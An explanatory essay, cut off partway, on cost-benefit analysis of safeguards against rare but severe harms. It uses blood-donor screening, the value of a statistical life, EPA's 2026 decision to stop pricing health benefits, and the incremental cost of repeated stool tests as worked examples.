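# Cost-benefit decisions about tests and safeguards against rare but severe harms

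## The choice and its basic arithmetic

Cost-benefit analysis of a safeguard compares its cost with the harm it prevents on average. This is fairly straightforward for common harms, because last year's accidents are a decent guide to next year's. It is harder for rare but severe harms, where a precaution costs money every day but only once in a while prevents a disaster. Drug regulators face this problem, as do companies deciding how thoroughly to examine an AI system before releasing it. Blood services face it whenever a manufacturer offers a test for another infection, and their work is a good example for learning the arithmetic because they keep counts of donations, positive results and infected patients.

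### A test that almost always finds nothing

In March 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licensed a second test that screens donated blood for malaria parasites, according to *FDA Approves Second Malaria Test for Blood Donors* (2026), a notice from AABB, the blood banks' professional association. Few American donors carry malaria, so if a blood service tested every donation, nearly all the results would be negative. The service has to decide whether testing every donation is worth the money.

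The decision starts from the *harm rate*, which is how often the harm, or the defect that causes it, occurs. Here it is the share of donations that carry the infection. If the service already screens for the infection by other means, the rate includes only infected donations that those tests miss. The risk that remains after existing safeguards is the *residual risk*. Kim, Park and colleagues (2012), in *Residual risk of transfusion-transmitted infection*, traced most of the residual risk in Korea to the window period, the time after a donor catches a virus but before a test can detect it.

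The test has a *sensitivity*, the share of dangerous items that it flags, and a *specificity*, the share of harmless items that it passes. A harmless item that the test flags is a *false positive*. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats sensitivity and specificity as fairly stable for a given test, so a service can apply values from earlier trials to its own donors.

A hypothetical service receives a million donations a year, and one in 100,000 carries an infection that current tests miss. The new test has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity and costs $5 per donation. Every good unit the service throws away because of a false positive costs $100.

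Ten of the million donations are infected, and the test flags nine of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,990, so the service discards about 10,000 good units. Testing costs $5 million and the discards cost $1 million. The total is $6 million, or about $667,000 for each infected donation caught.

Whether this is a good price depends on what an infection costs. Suppose each infection causes a loss of $2 million, including a money value for shortened or impaired life (economists infer such values from what people will pay for small reductions in risk). Preventing nine infections then avoids $18 million in losses, so the test has a net benefit of $12 million.

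### Why most alarms are false

Of the roughly 10,009 donations that the test flags, nine are infected, fewer than one in a thousand. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value, and *Optimization of Case Definitions for Sensitivity as a Preventive Strategy* gives the formula:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × harm rate) / (sensitivity × harm rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − harm rate))

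When the harm rate is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so better sensitivity hardly helps. A test that caught all ten infections would still flag 10,000 harmless donations.

Real blood tests have specificity far above 99%, but most of their alarms can still be false when an infection is rare. *Investigational Testing for Zika Virus among U.S. Blood Donors* (2018) reports the American Red Cross's screening of 4.3 million donations. The test reacted to 160 donations, and further testing confirmed 9 of them. Only 5.6% of the alarms were genuine, despite a specificity of 99.997%, because just 1 donation in about 480,000 was infected.

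In South Africa, by contrast, the national blood service has run individual gene tests for HIV and hepatitis B and C on about 18 million donations since 2005 and found 5,166 infections that older methods might have missed, according to The Herald's *SANBS marks 21 years of pioneering blood safety technology* (2026). At that rate, about 1 in 3,500 donations, the invented test would catch about 258 infections for the same $6 million, or about $23,000 per infection.

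How specific a screening test needs to be depends on what follows a positive result. *Molecular mechanisms of the preventable causes of cancer in the United States* makes this point about cancer screening, where a false alarm may lead to a skin biopsy or to abdominal surgery. In blood screening, a false alarm means losing a unit of blood and sometimes the donor as well. In *Occult Hepatitis B Infection in UK Blood Donors* (2021), a British advisory group called the Occult Blood Infection working group expected England to lose about 3,500 donors over ten years because of one new antibody test. Many people who test positive for that antibody cleared their infection long ago. The group put the cost of replacing a donor at £70, but warned that the losses would fall disproportionately on ethnic minority donors, whose blood some patients from the same background need. A flat discard cost, like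 the $100 above, does not account for effects like this.

### The break-even harm rate

Per donation, the test prevents an average loss of harm rate × sensitivity × loss per infection. Against this stand the price of the test and the average cost of false alarms, which is (1 − harm rate) × false-positive rate × discard cost. (The false-positive rate is one minus the specificity.) Nearly all donations are harmless, so 1 − harm rate is close enough to 1 to drop. Setting benefit equal to cost and solving for the harm rate gives the *break-even harm rate*, above which the test is worth buying:

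break-even harm rate ≈ (test cost + false-positive rate × discard cost) / (sensitivity × loss per infection)

For the invented service, the break-even rate is (5 + 0.01 × 100) / (0.9 × 2,000,000) = 6 / 1,800,000, or 1 in 300,000. The actual rate of 1 in 100,000 is three times as high, which is why the benefits came to three times the costs.

Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, derive the exact version, which adds the false-positive rate times the discard cost to the denominator. Here that means adding $1 to $1.8 million. They trace the underlying sum to Peirce, who in 1884 worked out the average profit from predicting tornadoes, and the thresholds to the physicians Pauker and Kassirer in 1980.

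When a test gives few false alarms, its break-even rate should be proportional to its price. *Congenital Chagas Disease in the United States*, a model of screening pregnant women for a parasitic infection, shows almost exactly this relationship. Universal screening saves money once prevalence passes 0.057% if the test costs $60 per pregnancy, and 0.0076% if it costs $8, so price and threshold both fall by a factor of 7.5.

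Böttcher and Felder also derive an upper threshold, above which the service does better to discard the blood untested. In the invented example, this threshold is an infection rate of about 1 in 2,100. Above it, the combined cost of testing and missed infections exceeds the $100 lost by discarding each unit, assuming the service can find safe replacement blood at that price. Infection rates are rarely this high across a whole donor population, but they may be in particular groups, which is the economic case for turning some donors away.

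Sensitivity affects the upper threshold much more than the lower one. Raising it from 90% to 99% barely moves the lower threshold, from 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 330,000, but moves the upper one from about 1 in 2,100 to about 1 in 210. A better test therefore lets a service accept donors it would otherwise have to exclude. South Africa's experience fits this. Its blood service dropped race-based profiling of donors when it adopted individual gene testing, and according to The Herald, black donors gave 4% of donations in 2005 and nearly 60% in 2026.

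### Whom to test

An average cost per infection can mislead because some donors are at higher risk than others. FDA's draft guidance *Recommendations to Reduce the Risk of Transfusion-Transmitted Malaria* (2025) proposed testing only donors at risk of malaria.

Suppose that a tenth of the invented service's donations come from recent travellers, including nine of the ten infected ones. Testing only the travellers costs $600,000 and catches 8.1 infections on average, at about $74,000 each. Extending the test to the other 900,000 donations costs another $5.4 million and catches 0.9 more, at $6 million each. The harm rate among those donations is 1 in 900,000, well below break-even. The original figure of $667,000 per infection caught is an average across both groups, so it doesn't show that testing is very good value for travellers and very poor value for other donors.

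Health economists usually measure health gains in *quality-adjusted life-years* (QALYs). A QALY is one year of life in full health, or its equivalent in longer but less healthy life. *Removing hepatitis C antibody testing for Australian blood donations* (Cheng, Hoad and colleagues, 2023) gives a year with chronic hepatitis C before cirrhosis a weight of 0.75, so four such years make three QALYs. The *incremental cost-effectiveness ratio* is an option's extra cost divided by its extra health gain, both compared with the next best option.

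Whether testing everyone is worth the cost depends on the alternative it is compared with. If each infection in the example takes away ten QALYs, the $2 million loss amounts to $200,000 per QALY. Testing everyone costs about $67,000 per QALY compared with testing no one, which is well below that threshold, but $600,000 per QALY compared with testing only the travellers, which is above it.

Official policy sometimes includes a break-even rate of this kind. The US public health agency (CDC, 2020) set a prevalence threshold of 0.1% for screening all adults for hepatitis C. It drew on studies that estimated the cost at about $50,000 per QALY at a prevalence of 0.07% and about $36,000 at 0.1%. No state's estimated prevalence fell below the threshold, so its exact value made little difference.

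### The number that matters most is the one least known

Holding everything else in the invented example fixed and varying only the harm rate gives the following.

| Harm rate | Infections caught per million donations | Share of alarms that are genuine | Cost per infection caught | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% | $67,000 | $174 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 0.09% | $667,000 | $12 million |
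| 1 in 300,000 | 3 | 0.03% | $2 million | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.9 | 0.009% | $6.7 million | −$4.2 million |

The service can get a quote for the test and measure its specificity on ordinary donations. An error in either input has a limited effect. If the test cost twice as much, for example, the break-even harm rate would rise from 1 in 300,000 to about 1 in 164,000. The actual harm rate is much harder to estimate because the existing tests miss the infections in question.

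The British hepatitis B review shows how widely estimates can differ. In 2018 a patient in England died of hepatitis B after a transfusion from a donor whom the routine tests had cleared, and a second probable case was identified that year. The Occult Blood Infection working group then tried to estimate how many such donations the tests were missing. A South African model gave 7.9 per million and an Australian one gave 41.3. The group judged neither model more robust, so it ran its economic analysis with both. Testing every English donation individually for viral DNA would cost £1.04 million per extra infection found under the South African model and £198,000 under the Australian one. The antibody test would cost £55,000 and £11,000 respectively.

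Those figures count infected donations rather than infected patients. (Cheng and colleagues use "residual risk" for the risk that a patient is infected, while the working group uses it for the risk that a donation is infected, so their figures are not directly comparable.) Older studies had found that about 5% of such donations passed the virus on, but the group thought the true share was probably closer to 60%. Multiplying the low estimates together and then the high ones gives a range of 0.4 to 25 transmissions per million donations. Because of this uncertainty, the group left health effects out of its model. It recommended the antibody test, which had the lowest cost per detection under both models, with a review after 12 months of real data. The analysis supports the choice of test more strongly than the decision to buy one at all, because it set no limit on what a detection was worth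 paying for.

Other screening models have the same weakness. In *Estimated Cost-effectiveness of Newborn Screening for Congenital Cytomegalovirus Infection in China*, prevalence affected the result more than any other input. Universal screening cost $6,532 per QALY at a prevalence of 0.2%, while targeted screening saved money at 2%. *Cost-Effectiveness of Alternative Blood-Screening Strategies for West Nile Virus* separately analyses three donor populations from states with different levels of infection, rather than giving a single national result.

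A service can often do without a precise harm rate, though, provided that the whole plausible range lies on one side of break-even. Australia tests donated blood for both the genetic material of the hepatitis C virus and antibodies to it. With the gene test alone, the estimated risk of infecting a patient is 1 in 66 million donations. Cheng and colleagues calculated that adding the antibody test would be worthwhile only if that risk were at least 1 in 2,424. This threshold is about 27,000 times the estimated risk, so the antibody test would still not be worth adding if the true risk were 10,000 times the estimate. (The paper gives the gap as over 60,000-fold because it compares the threshold with the risk when both tests are in use.)

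### Too little and too much

*Under-provision* means spending less on a safeguard than is justified by the expected harm it prevents, counted for everyone affected. *Over-provision* means spending more than that. Neither should be the default suspicion. In the table above, a service that refuses the test at 1 in 100,000 under-provides and one that buys it at 1 in a million over-provides, though both may have the same evidence.

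Outcomes are a poor guide to whether an organisation has spent too much or too little on a safeguard. Suppose a small service with 50,000 donations a year buys the invented test at a harm rate of 1 in 100,000. The test's benefits average three times its cost, yet in about 64% of years it will not catch a single infection. A death is also weak evidence that a service spent too little. The English case showed that the residual risk was above zero, which was already accepted. Whether the service had spent too little depended on how many more such donations there were and what it would cost to find them. German investigators considered a similar case, in which a patient caught hepatitis C from blood that the service had tested in pools. Individual testing would probably have prevented the infection, but the investigators concluded that such cases remained very rare.

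Cheng and colleagues think that blood operators have historically tended to reduce risk "at any cost". The Australian antibody test is a good example of over-provision, because it costs about A$11 million a year and adds almost no safety. But it is a second test for a virus that the first test already catches almost every time, and a service choosing its first test for an infection has no other test to rely on.

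## The value of a statistical life

The invented blood service's decision depended heavily on its estimate that each infection cost $2 million. If each infection cost $500,000 instead, the break-even harm rate would rise from 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 75,000, and the test would not be worth buying at the actual rate of 1 in 100,000. For infections that can kill, much of the loss is the monetary value placed on an early death.

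The *value of a statistical life* (VSL) is what a group would together pay for small risk reductions that add up to one expected death prevented. Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, and each would pay $100 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average this would prevent one death, so the VSL is $10 million. The same sum works for a single person:

VSL = amount paid / reduction in the risk of death

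Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, stress that the value of a statistical life (VSL) measures what people will pay for slightly more safety, not the value of a human life. The US Environmental Protection Agency has recently used a VSL of $12 million. At that value, a loss of $2 million corresponds to an infection that kills one patient in six and does no other harm.

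### Wages and surveys

Hardly anyone buys a 1 in 100,000 reduction in the risk of death by itself, so economists infer its price from other choices people make. US agencies rely mainly on wages. Suppose one job carries an extra 1 in 25,000 risk of death each year and pays $480 more than a safer job that is otherwise similar. The workers who take it accept $480 for that risk, which implies a VSL of $12 million.

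In practice the two jobs always differ in more than their danger. Dangerous jobs are often unpleasant in other ways, and extra pay for noise or night shifts can be mistaken for extra pay for danger, which makes the estimate too high. Other errors make it too low. People who mind danger least tend to take the dangerous jobs, death rates are usually recorded for whole industries or occupations rather than for each worker, and some workers don't know the risk. Even a perfect estimate would mostly describe sudden accidents among adults of working age, whereas polluted air and infected blood often kill older people after years of illness.

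Surveys can cover any cause of death and any group of people. But respondents don't have to pay what they say they would, so their answers tend to be too high, and most people find tiny probabilities hard to judge. *Willingness to Pay for Health Protection* (Hammitt and Graham, 1999) showed that stated payments rise much less than proportionally with the size of the risk reduction. If people would pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk but only $150 to remove a risk five times as large, the VSL is either $10 million or $3 million, depending on which risk the survey uses.

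British researchers tried to avoid this problem in the late 1990s by splitting the question in two. They asked people what they would pay to avoid a non-fatal injury that was otherwise certain, and then what risk of death they would accept from a treatment that prevented it. Someone who would pay £5,000 to avoid the injury, and who thinks it as bad as a 1 in 200 risk of death, has an implied VSL of £1 million. The UK's official figure still derives from this work, which surveyed only 167 people.

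Hubbell and Krupnick point to a 2025 review by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that covered 277 VSL studies from 49 countries. They take the long record of research and official review as a sign that the remaining uncertainty is acceptable for policy. That inference is reasonable for random error, but the record is weaker evidence against biases in the methods themselves, since most of the studies use one of the same two.

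### Two prices for a year of life

*Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations* (Milford, 2026) reports that the $12 million EPA has used comes from wage studies. The US Department of Transportation used $13.7 million for 2024. The UK Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, the *Green Book* (2022), gives about £2 million for a prevented death, roughly a quarter of the American figures. Differences in income explain part of the gap, and the choice between wage studies and surveys probably explains more. The gap is large enough to reverse the invented blood service's decision.

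A VSL also implies a price for a year of life. If someone dies 40 years early, a VSL of £2 million comes to £50,000 for each year lost, or about £67,000 if the analyst discounts later years at 1.5%. The discounted figure is close to the £70,000 that the *Green Book* puts on a QALY. Over the same 40 years, a VSL of $12 million comes to $300,000 a year, or about $520,000 with discounting at 3%.

Health systems use much lower values per QALY. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides what treatments the National Health Service should offer in England, long used a threshold of £20,000 to £30,000. In December 2025 the UK government announced an increase to £25,000 to £35,000. British officials may therefore value a healthy year at £70,000 when they assess a road but at no more than half that when they assess a drug.

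The two figures differ because the health service has a fixed budget, so when it pays for an expensive treatment, other patients lose care. A threshold like NICE's is meant to reflect the health those patients lose, while a VSL reflects what people would pay from their own pockets. A blood service that draws on a fixed health budget therefore has reason to use the lower figure, while a regulator whose rule raises prices for consumers has reason to use the higher one.

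### Statistical and identified lives

Before the 1960s, analysts who put a monetary value on a death usually counted lost earnings, which made a pensioner's death almost costless. The economist Thomas Schelling proposed asking what a reduction in risk was worth to the people who faced it. He knew that the public sympathizes more with a particular person in danger than with unknown future victims. In *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*, Schelling (1968) imagined a six-year-old girl who needs an expensive operation to live until Christmas, and many strangers who mail coins to help her. The same people hardly react to news that, without a sales tax, hospitals in Massachusetts will deteriorate and preventable deaths will rise slightly. The girl is an *identified life*, and the future hospital patients, who are also real people, are *statistical lives*.

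Schelling hoped to avoid pricing lives by pricing risks instead. Banzhaf (2014), in *Retrospectives*, a history of the idea, thinks this only made the moral argument more difficult. He traces the dispute to the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force after the Second World War. RAND preferred not to value airmen's lives in its planning studies, but the Air Force insisted that RAND address the question.

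The philosopher John Broome made the best-known attack on Schelling's approach in *Trying to Value a Life* (1978). Suppose a project will kill one person out of 100,000, and nobody knows who. Each of them would accept $100 for a 1 in 100,000 risk, so the project passes if it brings more than $10 million in other benefits. If the planners learn the victim's name before work begins, the project fails the same test, because no sum would compensate that person for certain death. Nothing has changed except what the planners know. They also knew from the start that the project would fail once they learned the name, whichever name it was, so it seems wrong for their ignorance to count in its favour. Broome concluded that compensation in money is the wrong test for decisions about life and death, not that governments should cancel every project that will kill someone.

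Economists replied that a government has to decide with the information it has. If who will die is still a matter of chance, no one can identify the victim in advance, and everyone may really prefer to accept the risk. Among later philosophers, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2013) defend a version of Broome's reasoning in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, while Frick (2015) argues in *Contractualism and Social Risk* that planners can justify a policy to each person by that person's prospects at the time. On Frick's view, they can justify a vaccine that gives every child better odds, even though a few children will still die.

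Broome's argument seems strongest when a project imposes a death on one person for other people's gain. Refusing a safeguard is often different, because the money saved can protect other people, who are also particular individuals. If no sum could outweigh a death, Australia's blood service would have to keep its second hepatitis C test however small the risk became, even if the money could save more patients elsewhere. A VSL is a defensible way to compare such uses of money, but that doesn't make $12 million fair compensation for a death or a measure of what a family loses when a patient dies after a service has declined a test.

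### Income, age and consent

Poor people usually pay less than rich people for the same reduction in risk, because they have more urgent uses for the money. If an agency used each group's own VSL, it would spend more on protecting rich neighbourhoods. Agencies avoid this by applying one national average to everyone.

Using an average VSL can leave people worse off when they pay for their own protection. Suppose the residents of a poor town would each pay at most $40 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death from their water. At a VSL of $12 million, removing the risk is worth $120 per person, so a regulator might order water treatment that costs each resident $100, which is $60 more than they think it is worth. This objection doesn't apply if taxpayers elsewhere cover the cost, so a single VSL is easier to defend for publicly funded safeguards than for those that poor households must buy.

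One objection to the VSL is that it gives a death at 85 the same weight as a death at 25. In the early 2000s, an alternative EPA analysis of one air pollution plan valued people over 70 at 37% less than others. Opponents called this the "senior death discount", and the agency dropped it in 2003. Milford reports that some economists would rather value the years of life lost, but that researchers still have to work out how the value of a year changes between childhood and old age. Older people do not seem to value safety in proportion to the years they have left. Alberini, Cropper and colleagues (2004), in *Does the Value of a Statistical Life Vary with Age and Health Status?*, found only weak evidence that willingness to pay falls with age, and only after 70.

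This matters a lot for blood services because many transfusion patients are old or seriously ill. The death of a patient with eight healthy years left counts as a $12 million loss under the VSL, but $1.6 million at the earlier example's $200,000 per QALY.

The objection about consent is the hardest of the three to answer. A worker who takes a dangerous job for higher pay has agreed to the risk, but a child living near a power plant has not. Even the worker's agreement may mean little. Elizabeth Anderson, in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), argues that people often take dangerous jobs because they have families to support and few alternatives, so their wages don't show how they value their lives.

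The usual reply is that a regulator can't ask millions of people for individual consent, and that it puts an implicit price on risk whenever it chooses less than the strictest possible rule. Making the price explicit at least lets outsiders criticise it. This reply works better for a public body that spends the public's money on the public's safety than for a company that profits from a risk to others, which may be one reason jurors react badly to firms that price lives. For such a company, the relevant amount is arguably what the people at risk would accept in return for bearing the danger, which can be far more than they could pay to avoid it.

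### A price for small changes

For small risks, the amount people would pay to avoid a risk is close in theory to the amount they would accept to bear it. For large risks the two amounts diverge, and neither equals the VSL multiplied by the risk.

A simple model shows why. Suppose a person has $1 million, cares nothing for money left behind after death, and ranks options by the chance of survival multiplied by wealth to the power of 0.1. (This exponent gives a VSL of $10 million for tiny risks.) To remove a risk of death p, the person would pay at most

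$1 million × [1 − (1 − p)^10]

and to take on the same risk would demand at least

$1 million × [1/(1 − p)^10 − 1].

| Risk of death | VSL × risk | Most the person would pay to remove it | Least the person would accept to bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $9,955 | $10,055 |
| 1 in 10 | $1 million | $651,000 | $1.87 million |
| 1 in 2 | $5 million | $999,000 | $1.02 billion |
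| Certain death | $10 million | $1 million | no finite sum |

The exact values depend on the assumed formula, but the limit on payment does not, because nobody can pay more than they can raise. In this model, multiplying the VSL by the risk works well for risks up to about 1 in 1,000 but is badly wrong at 1 in 10. The bottom right cell shows the case of Broome's victim. Broome's argument and the standard theory both imply that a price for small risks can't determine what a certain death is worth to the person who dies.

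Catastrophes raise a second problem, even when each person's risk is small. The United States has about 340 million people. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all of them gives 340 expected deaths, and at $12 million each, removing that chance is worth about $4.1 billion. If each person instead faces a separate one-in-a-million risk, about 340 scattered people die. The VSL gives the same $4.1 billion because each person's risk is unchanged, even though the country would easily survive those deaths and would not survive the catastrophe.

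The value of a statistical life (VSL) counts each person's interest in staying alive. It leaves out the institutions and knowledge that would be lost if everyone died, and the future generations who would never exist. The economist Charles Jones has used a VSL to estimate what reducing AI risk is worth. Such an estimate is best read as the value to people now alive.

Multiplying the VSL by the whole population makes less sense as a way to price the catastrophe itself. The result is about $4,100 trillion, more than a century of US output, which nobody could pay. The calculation works only for small reductions in the chance of catastrophe.

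### EPA stops pricing health benefits

On 15 January 2026 EPA published new emission limits for gas turbines, which power companies and, increasingly, data centres use to generate electricity. The limits cover nitrogen oxides, which help to form ozone and fine particles, two pollutants that shorten lives. For decades EPA had estimated how many deaths such rules would prevent and multiplied that number by a VSL, but it did not do so for this rule. In its economic analysis, EPA (2026) argued that its past estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision". It said it would keep counting tons of emissions but would not put a money value on cutting fine particles or ozone until it had enough confidence in the modelling.

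Some of EPA's complaints have merit. For smaller rules, it had multiplied tons of pollution by an average health benefit per ton, although a ton released near a city does more harm than one released in a desert. EPA also argued that health effects become harder to estimate as the air gets cleaner, and that it might need to treat pollution below the legal limit separately.

Milford, who once sat on EPA's Science Advisory Board, replies that the agency already had ways to show such uncertainty. For its 2024 version of the turbine rule, EPA took death risks from two studies, one of 1.6 million adults and one of 68.5 million older people, and published a low and a high estimate. She adds that recent large studies have linked more fine particles to more deaths even at low concentrations, with no apparent safe level. Hubbell and Krupnick object that EPA applied its doubts only to benefits, because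 it still reported costs in dollars. EPA acknowledged in its analysis that it lacked data on the controls many smaller turbines would use, so it substituted the cost of another technology and probably overestimated the total.

W. Kip Viscusi, an economist who helped create the government's method of valuing health risks, told the Associated Press that assigning zero value to expected lives saved was "unprecedented". He warned in the same report, which Newsday carried, that giving up such estimates would undermine the rationale for all health, safety and environmental regulation. The EPA's spokeswoman said that declining to put a money value on health effects did not mean ignoring them.

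### Does unmeasured mean zero?

In its cost summary for the turbine rule, EPA weighs the cost of better controls against fuel savings from more efficient turbines and estimates a net saving of $34 million to $87 million at a 3% discount rate. This total leaves out health effects, so it is the same as it would be if they were worth nothing. The summary counts 30 years of fuel savings for the new turbines, but the emission estimates stop in 2032.

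The missing number could be a cost instead of a benefit, though. Compared with keeping the old rule, EPA's yearly estimates for 2027 to 2032 add up to anything from a cut of about 765 tons of nitrogen oxides to an increase of about 220 tons. The loss is larger compared with the stricter rule EPA proposed under the previous administration. EPA (2024) expected the proposal to cut 2,659 tons in 2032 alone, against 15 to 296 tons under the final rule, and put the proposal's net benefits at up to $340 million. Utility Dive gives the proposal's cost as $166 million.

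It is less clear that the missing number changed the decision. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) explains that the Clean Air Act bases turbine limits on the best available technology, taking its cost into account, and doesn't require EPA to weigh that cost against the money value of better health. Presidents have required this wider analysis by executive order, but courts don't enforce it. But the law professor Dan Farber, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Move to Mute Air Rule Health Costs Eases Deregulation* (2026), thinks it is "arbitrary and capricious" to respond to uncertainty by dropping the benefits. US courts can overturn agency decisions on that ground.

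The Supreme Court held in 2001 that EPA may not consider costs when it sets national air quality standards, so health takes priority whether or not anyone has priced it. In 2024 the agency tightened its limit for fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. Under new leadership, it later asked a federal appeals court to strike down the change, partly because the previous leadership had not considered costs. The court refused on 26 June 2026 (King 2026, *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule*), finding that the agency's arguments "lack merit" (AP 2026). A month later, Silva (2026) reported in *EPA violated key soot standard in Clean Air Act, court rules* that EPA had lost again in court over the same standard, which it now has until early 2027 to implement. Neither ruling settles whether the agency may stop pricing health benefits in its other analyses.

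EPA's practice of leaving health effects out of its estimates has spread. Milford reports that the agency's final rule on waste incinerators was weaker than the version proposed in 2024, and that EPA did not estimate the lost health benefits. In a proposal to relax controls on plants that sterilise medical and other products, the agency estimated the industry's savings but not the harm from more ethylene oxide, which causes cancer.

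Omissions like these can change whether a decision's benefits appear to exceed its costs. In September 2026, EPA repealed its greenhouse gas standards for power plants, which had also reduced other pollutants. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that the lost health benefits are worth more than twice the savings EPA claimed. EPA now distrusts the kind of modelling behind this estimate, but the estimate would have to be more than double the true value for the savings to cover the health losses. EPA might still have repealed the standards if it had published the estimate, but Richard Revesz, a law professor quoted by GBH, says that benefits are easier to ignore when only the costs have a dollar figure.

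Blood screening is a counterexample to the general claim that unmeasured benefits count as zero. The British hepatitis B group also left uncertain health benefits out of its model, yet it recommended a new test. It would have recommended no test if it had counted those benefits as zero. The people deciding choose how much weight to give an unmeasured benefit, and they may give it too much as easily as too little. The benefit counts as zero when they or the public judge by a total that leaves it out.

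A dollar value isn't always necessary to avoid this. Robinson reports in *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution* that EPA expected the 2024 limit on fine particles to cost about $590 million in 2032 and to prevent at least 2,000 deaths that year. That is at most $295,000 per death prevented, so the limit passes a cost-benefit test at the American VSL, the British VSL, or a value far below either. But this comparison requires an estimate of deaths prevented, and EPA's turbine analysis estimates only tons of pollution.

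## What one more test costs and gains

A blood service usually runs several tests already, so the benefit of a new one is limited to the infections the others miss. The service should therefore judge the new test by its *incremental cost* per extra infection found, not by the *average cost* of the whole programme. The same applies to the invented service when it considers testing donors who haven't travelled.

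### The sixth stool test

The best-known illustration comes from Neuhauser and Lewicki's 1975 paper *What Do We Gain from the Sixth Stool Guaiac?* Guaiac is a plant resin that changes colour when a stool sample contains blood, a possible sign of bowel cancer. At the time, the American Cancer Society recommended six of these tests per person.

Baker (1999), in *Cost-effectiveness analysis*, reproduces the paper's calculation. In it, 72 of 10,000 people have cancer. Each stool test detects 11 of every 12 cancers that earlier tests missed, and wrongly flags 3% of healthy people. Anyone who tests positive has a bowel X-ray and takes no more stool tests.

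| Test | Cancers this test finds | Extra cost of this test | Incremental cost per cancer found | Average cost per cancer found so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 66 | $77,550 | $1,175 | $1,175 |
| 2nd | 5.5 | $30,206 | $5,492 | $1,507 |
| 3rd | 0.458 | $22,527 | $49,150 | $1,811 |
| 4th | 0.038 | $17,934 | $469,545 | $2,059 |
| 5th | 0.003 | $15,038 | $4,724,666 | $2,267 |
| 6th | 0.0003 | $12,494 | $47,104,652 | $2,441 |

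The six-test programme has a low average cost, but the sixth test costs about $47 million per cancer found, roughly 19,000 times the average. This is because each test leaves only a twelfth as many undetected cancers for the next one to find, while the cost of testing falls much more slowly.

Neuhauser and Lewicki made the generous assumption that finding a cancer saves a life. If so, a service could keep adding tests until the incremental cost per cancer found exceeded the value of a statistical life (VSL). A VSL of $12 million today is roughly $2 million in 1975 prices, which would justify the fourth test but not the fifth.

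Analysts have made the same mistake with real programmes. Graves, McKinnon and colleagues (2005), in *Re-interpreting the data on the cost and effectiveness of population screening*, reworked an Australian study of bowel cancer screening that had reported only average ratios. Combining a yearly stool test with an X-ray every three years cost an average of A$60,529 per year of life gained, below the original study's limit of about A$65,000. But compared with the X-ray alone, the combination gained 836 more years of life for another A$117 million, or A$139,952 for each extra year, more than twice the limit.

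### The trouble with the $47 million

The distinction between average and incremental cost is sound, but the $47 million figure probably isn't. It assumes the tests are independent, so that a cancer missed five times is as likely as any other to show up on the sixth. Eddy (1981), in *Screening for Colon Cancer*, a study for the US Congress, called it "quite unrealistic" to give a test a fixed detection rate, because the rate rises from almost zero for a tiny cancer to almost 100% for a very large one. *Effectiveness, benefit harm and cost effectiveness of colorectal cancer screening in Austria* adds that flat growths, which are common on the right side of the bowel, probably bleed less. A test may therefore miss the same growth year after year.

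Small departures from the assumption can greatly change the sixth test's cost per cancer found. Suppose 71 of the 72 cancers fit it, but one bleeds so rarely that each test has only a 30% chance of detecting it. The sixth test then has about a 5% chance of being the first to find that cancer, and its cost per cancer found drops from $47 million to about $250,000. If that cancer never bleeds, more stool tests won't find it.

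The 11 out of 12 may also be the wrong number to use. Eddy describes a 1971 report by David Greegor, an Ohio physician, on 12 symptomless cancers, 11 of which tested positive. Greegor routinely took two samples a day for three days. If the paper's figure came from his work, which seems likely, then 11 out of 12 is the detection rate for all six samples together. A single sample would detect only about 34% of cancers, assuming the samples are independent. With the paper's costs unchanged, the sixth sample would then find about three cancers at roughly $4,100 each, which is excellent value.

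Later evidence fits this reading better. HealthDay's *Single Fecal Test Inadequate for Detecting Colon Cancer* reports on a study of more than 2,500 people, in which six samples taken at home detected 23.9% of likely cancers and one sample taken in a doctor's office detected 4.9%. Neuhauser and Lewicki's figures imply that six tests should find only 9% more cancers than one test does. Six independent tests that each detect 4.9% of cancers would together detect about 26%, which is close to the actual result, although the different ways of collecting the samples may explain part of the difference between the six-sample and one-sample results.

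Baker writes that the American Cancer Society recommended fewer tests after the paper came out. But six samples were still the practice when Eddy wrote, and Lin (2005) notes in *Office FOBT Not Reliable Detector of Colorectal Cancer* that the trials in which screening reduced deaths had used six. A doctor who accepted the $47 million figure and stopped at one sample would have missed most of the cancers that six can find.

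Eddy modelled a 50-year-old woman who has a yearly stool test and asked how often a doctor should also inspect her lower bowel with a rigid tube. Inspecting every five years gave about 89% of the extra life expectancy of inspecting yearly, for 13% of the cost. The last 11% of the benefit cost about 54 times as much per day of life gained as the rest. That multiple assumes that three-quarters of bowel cancers start as polyps, which doctors can remove. The assumption is disputed, and if only a quarter start that way, the multiple falls to about five. Yearly inspection is worse value than five-yearly inspection under either assumption, but by very different margins.

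### Gene tests for blood

Older blood tests mainly detect antibodies, which the body takes weeks to make. *Nucleic acid testing* detects a virus's genetic material, so it finds infections earlier. American blood services introduced it for HIV and hepatitis C around 1999, in addition to antibody tests that already detected nearly every infected donor. To save money, they pooled samples from 16 or 24 donations and tested the donations separately only if the pool was positive.

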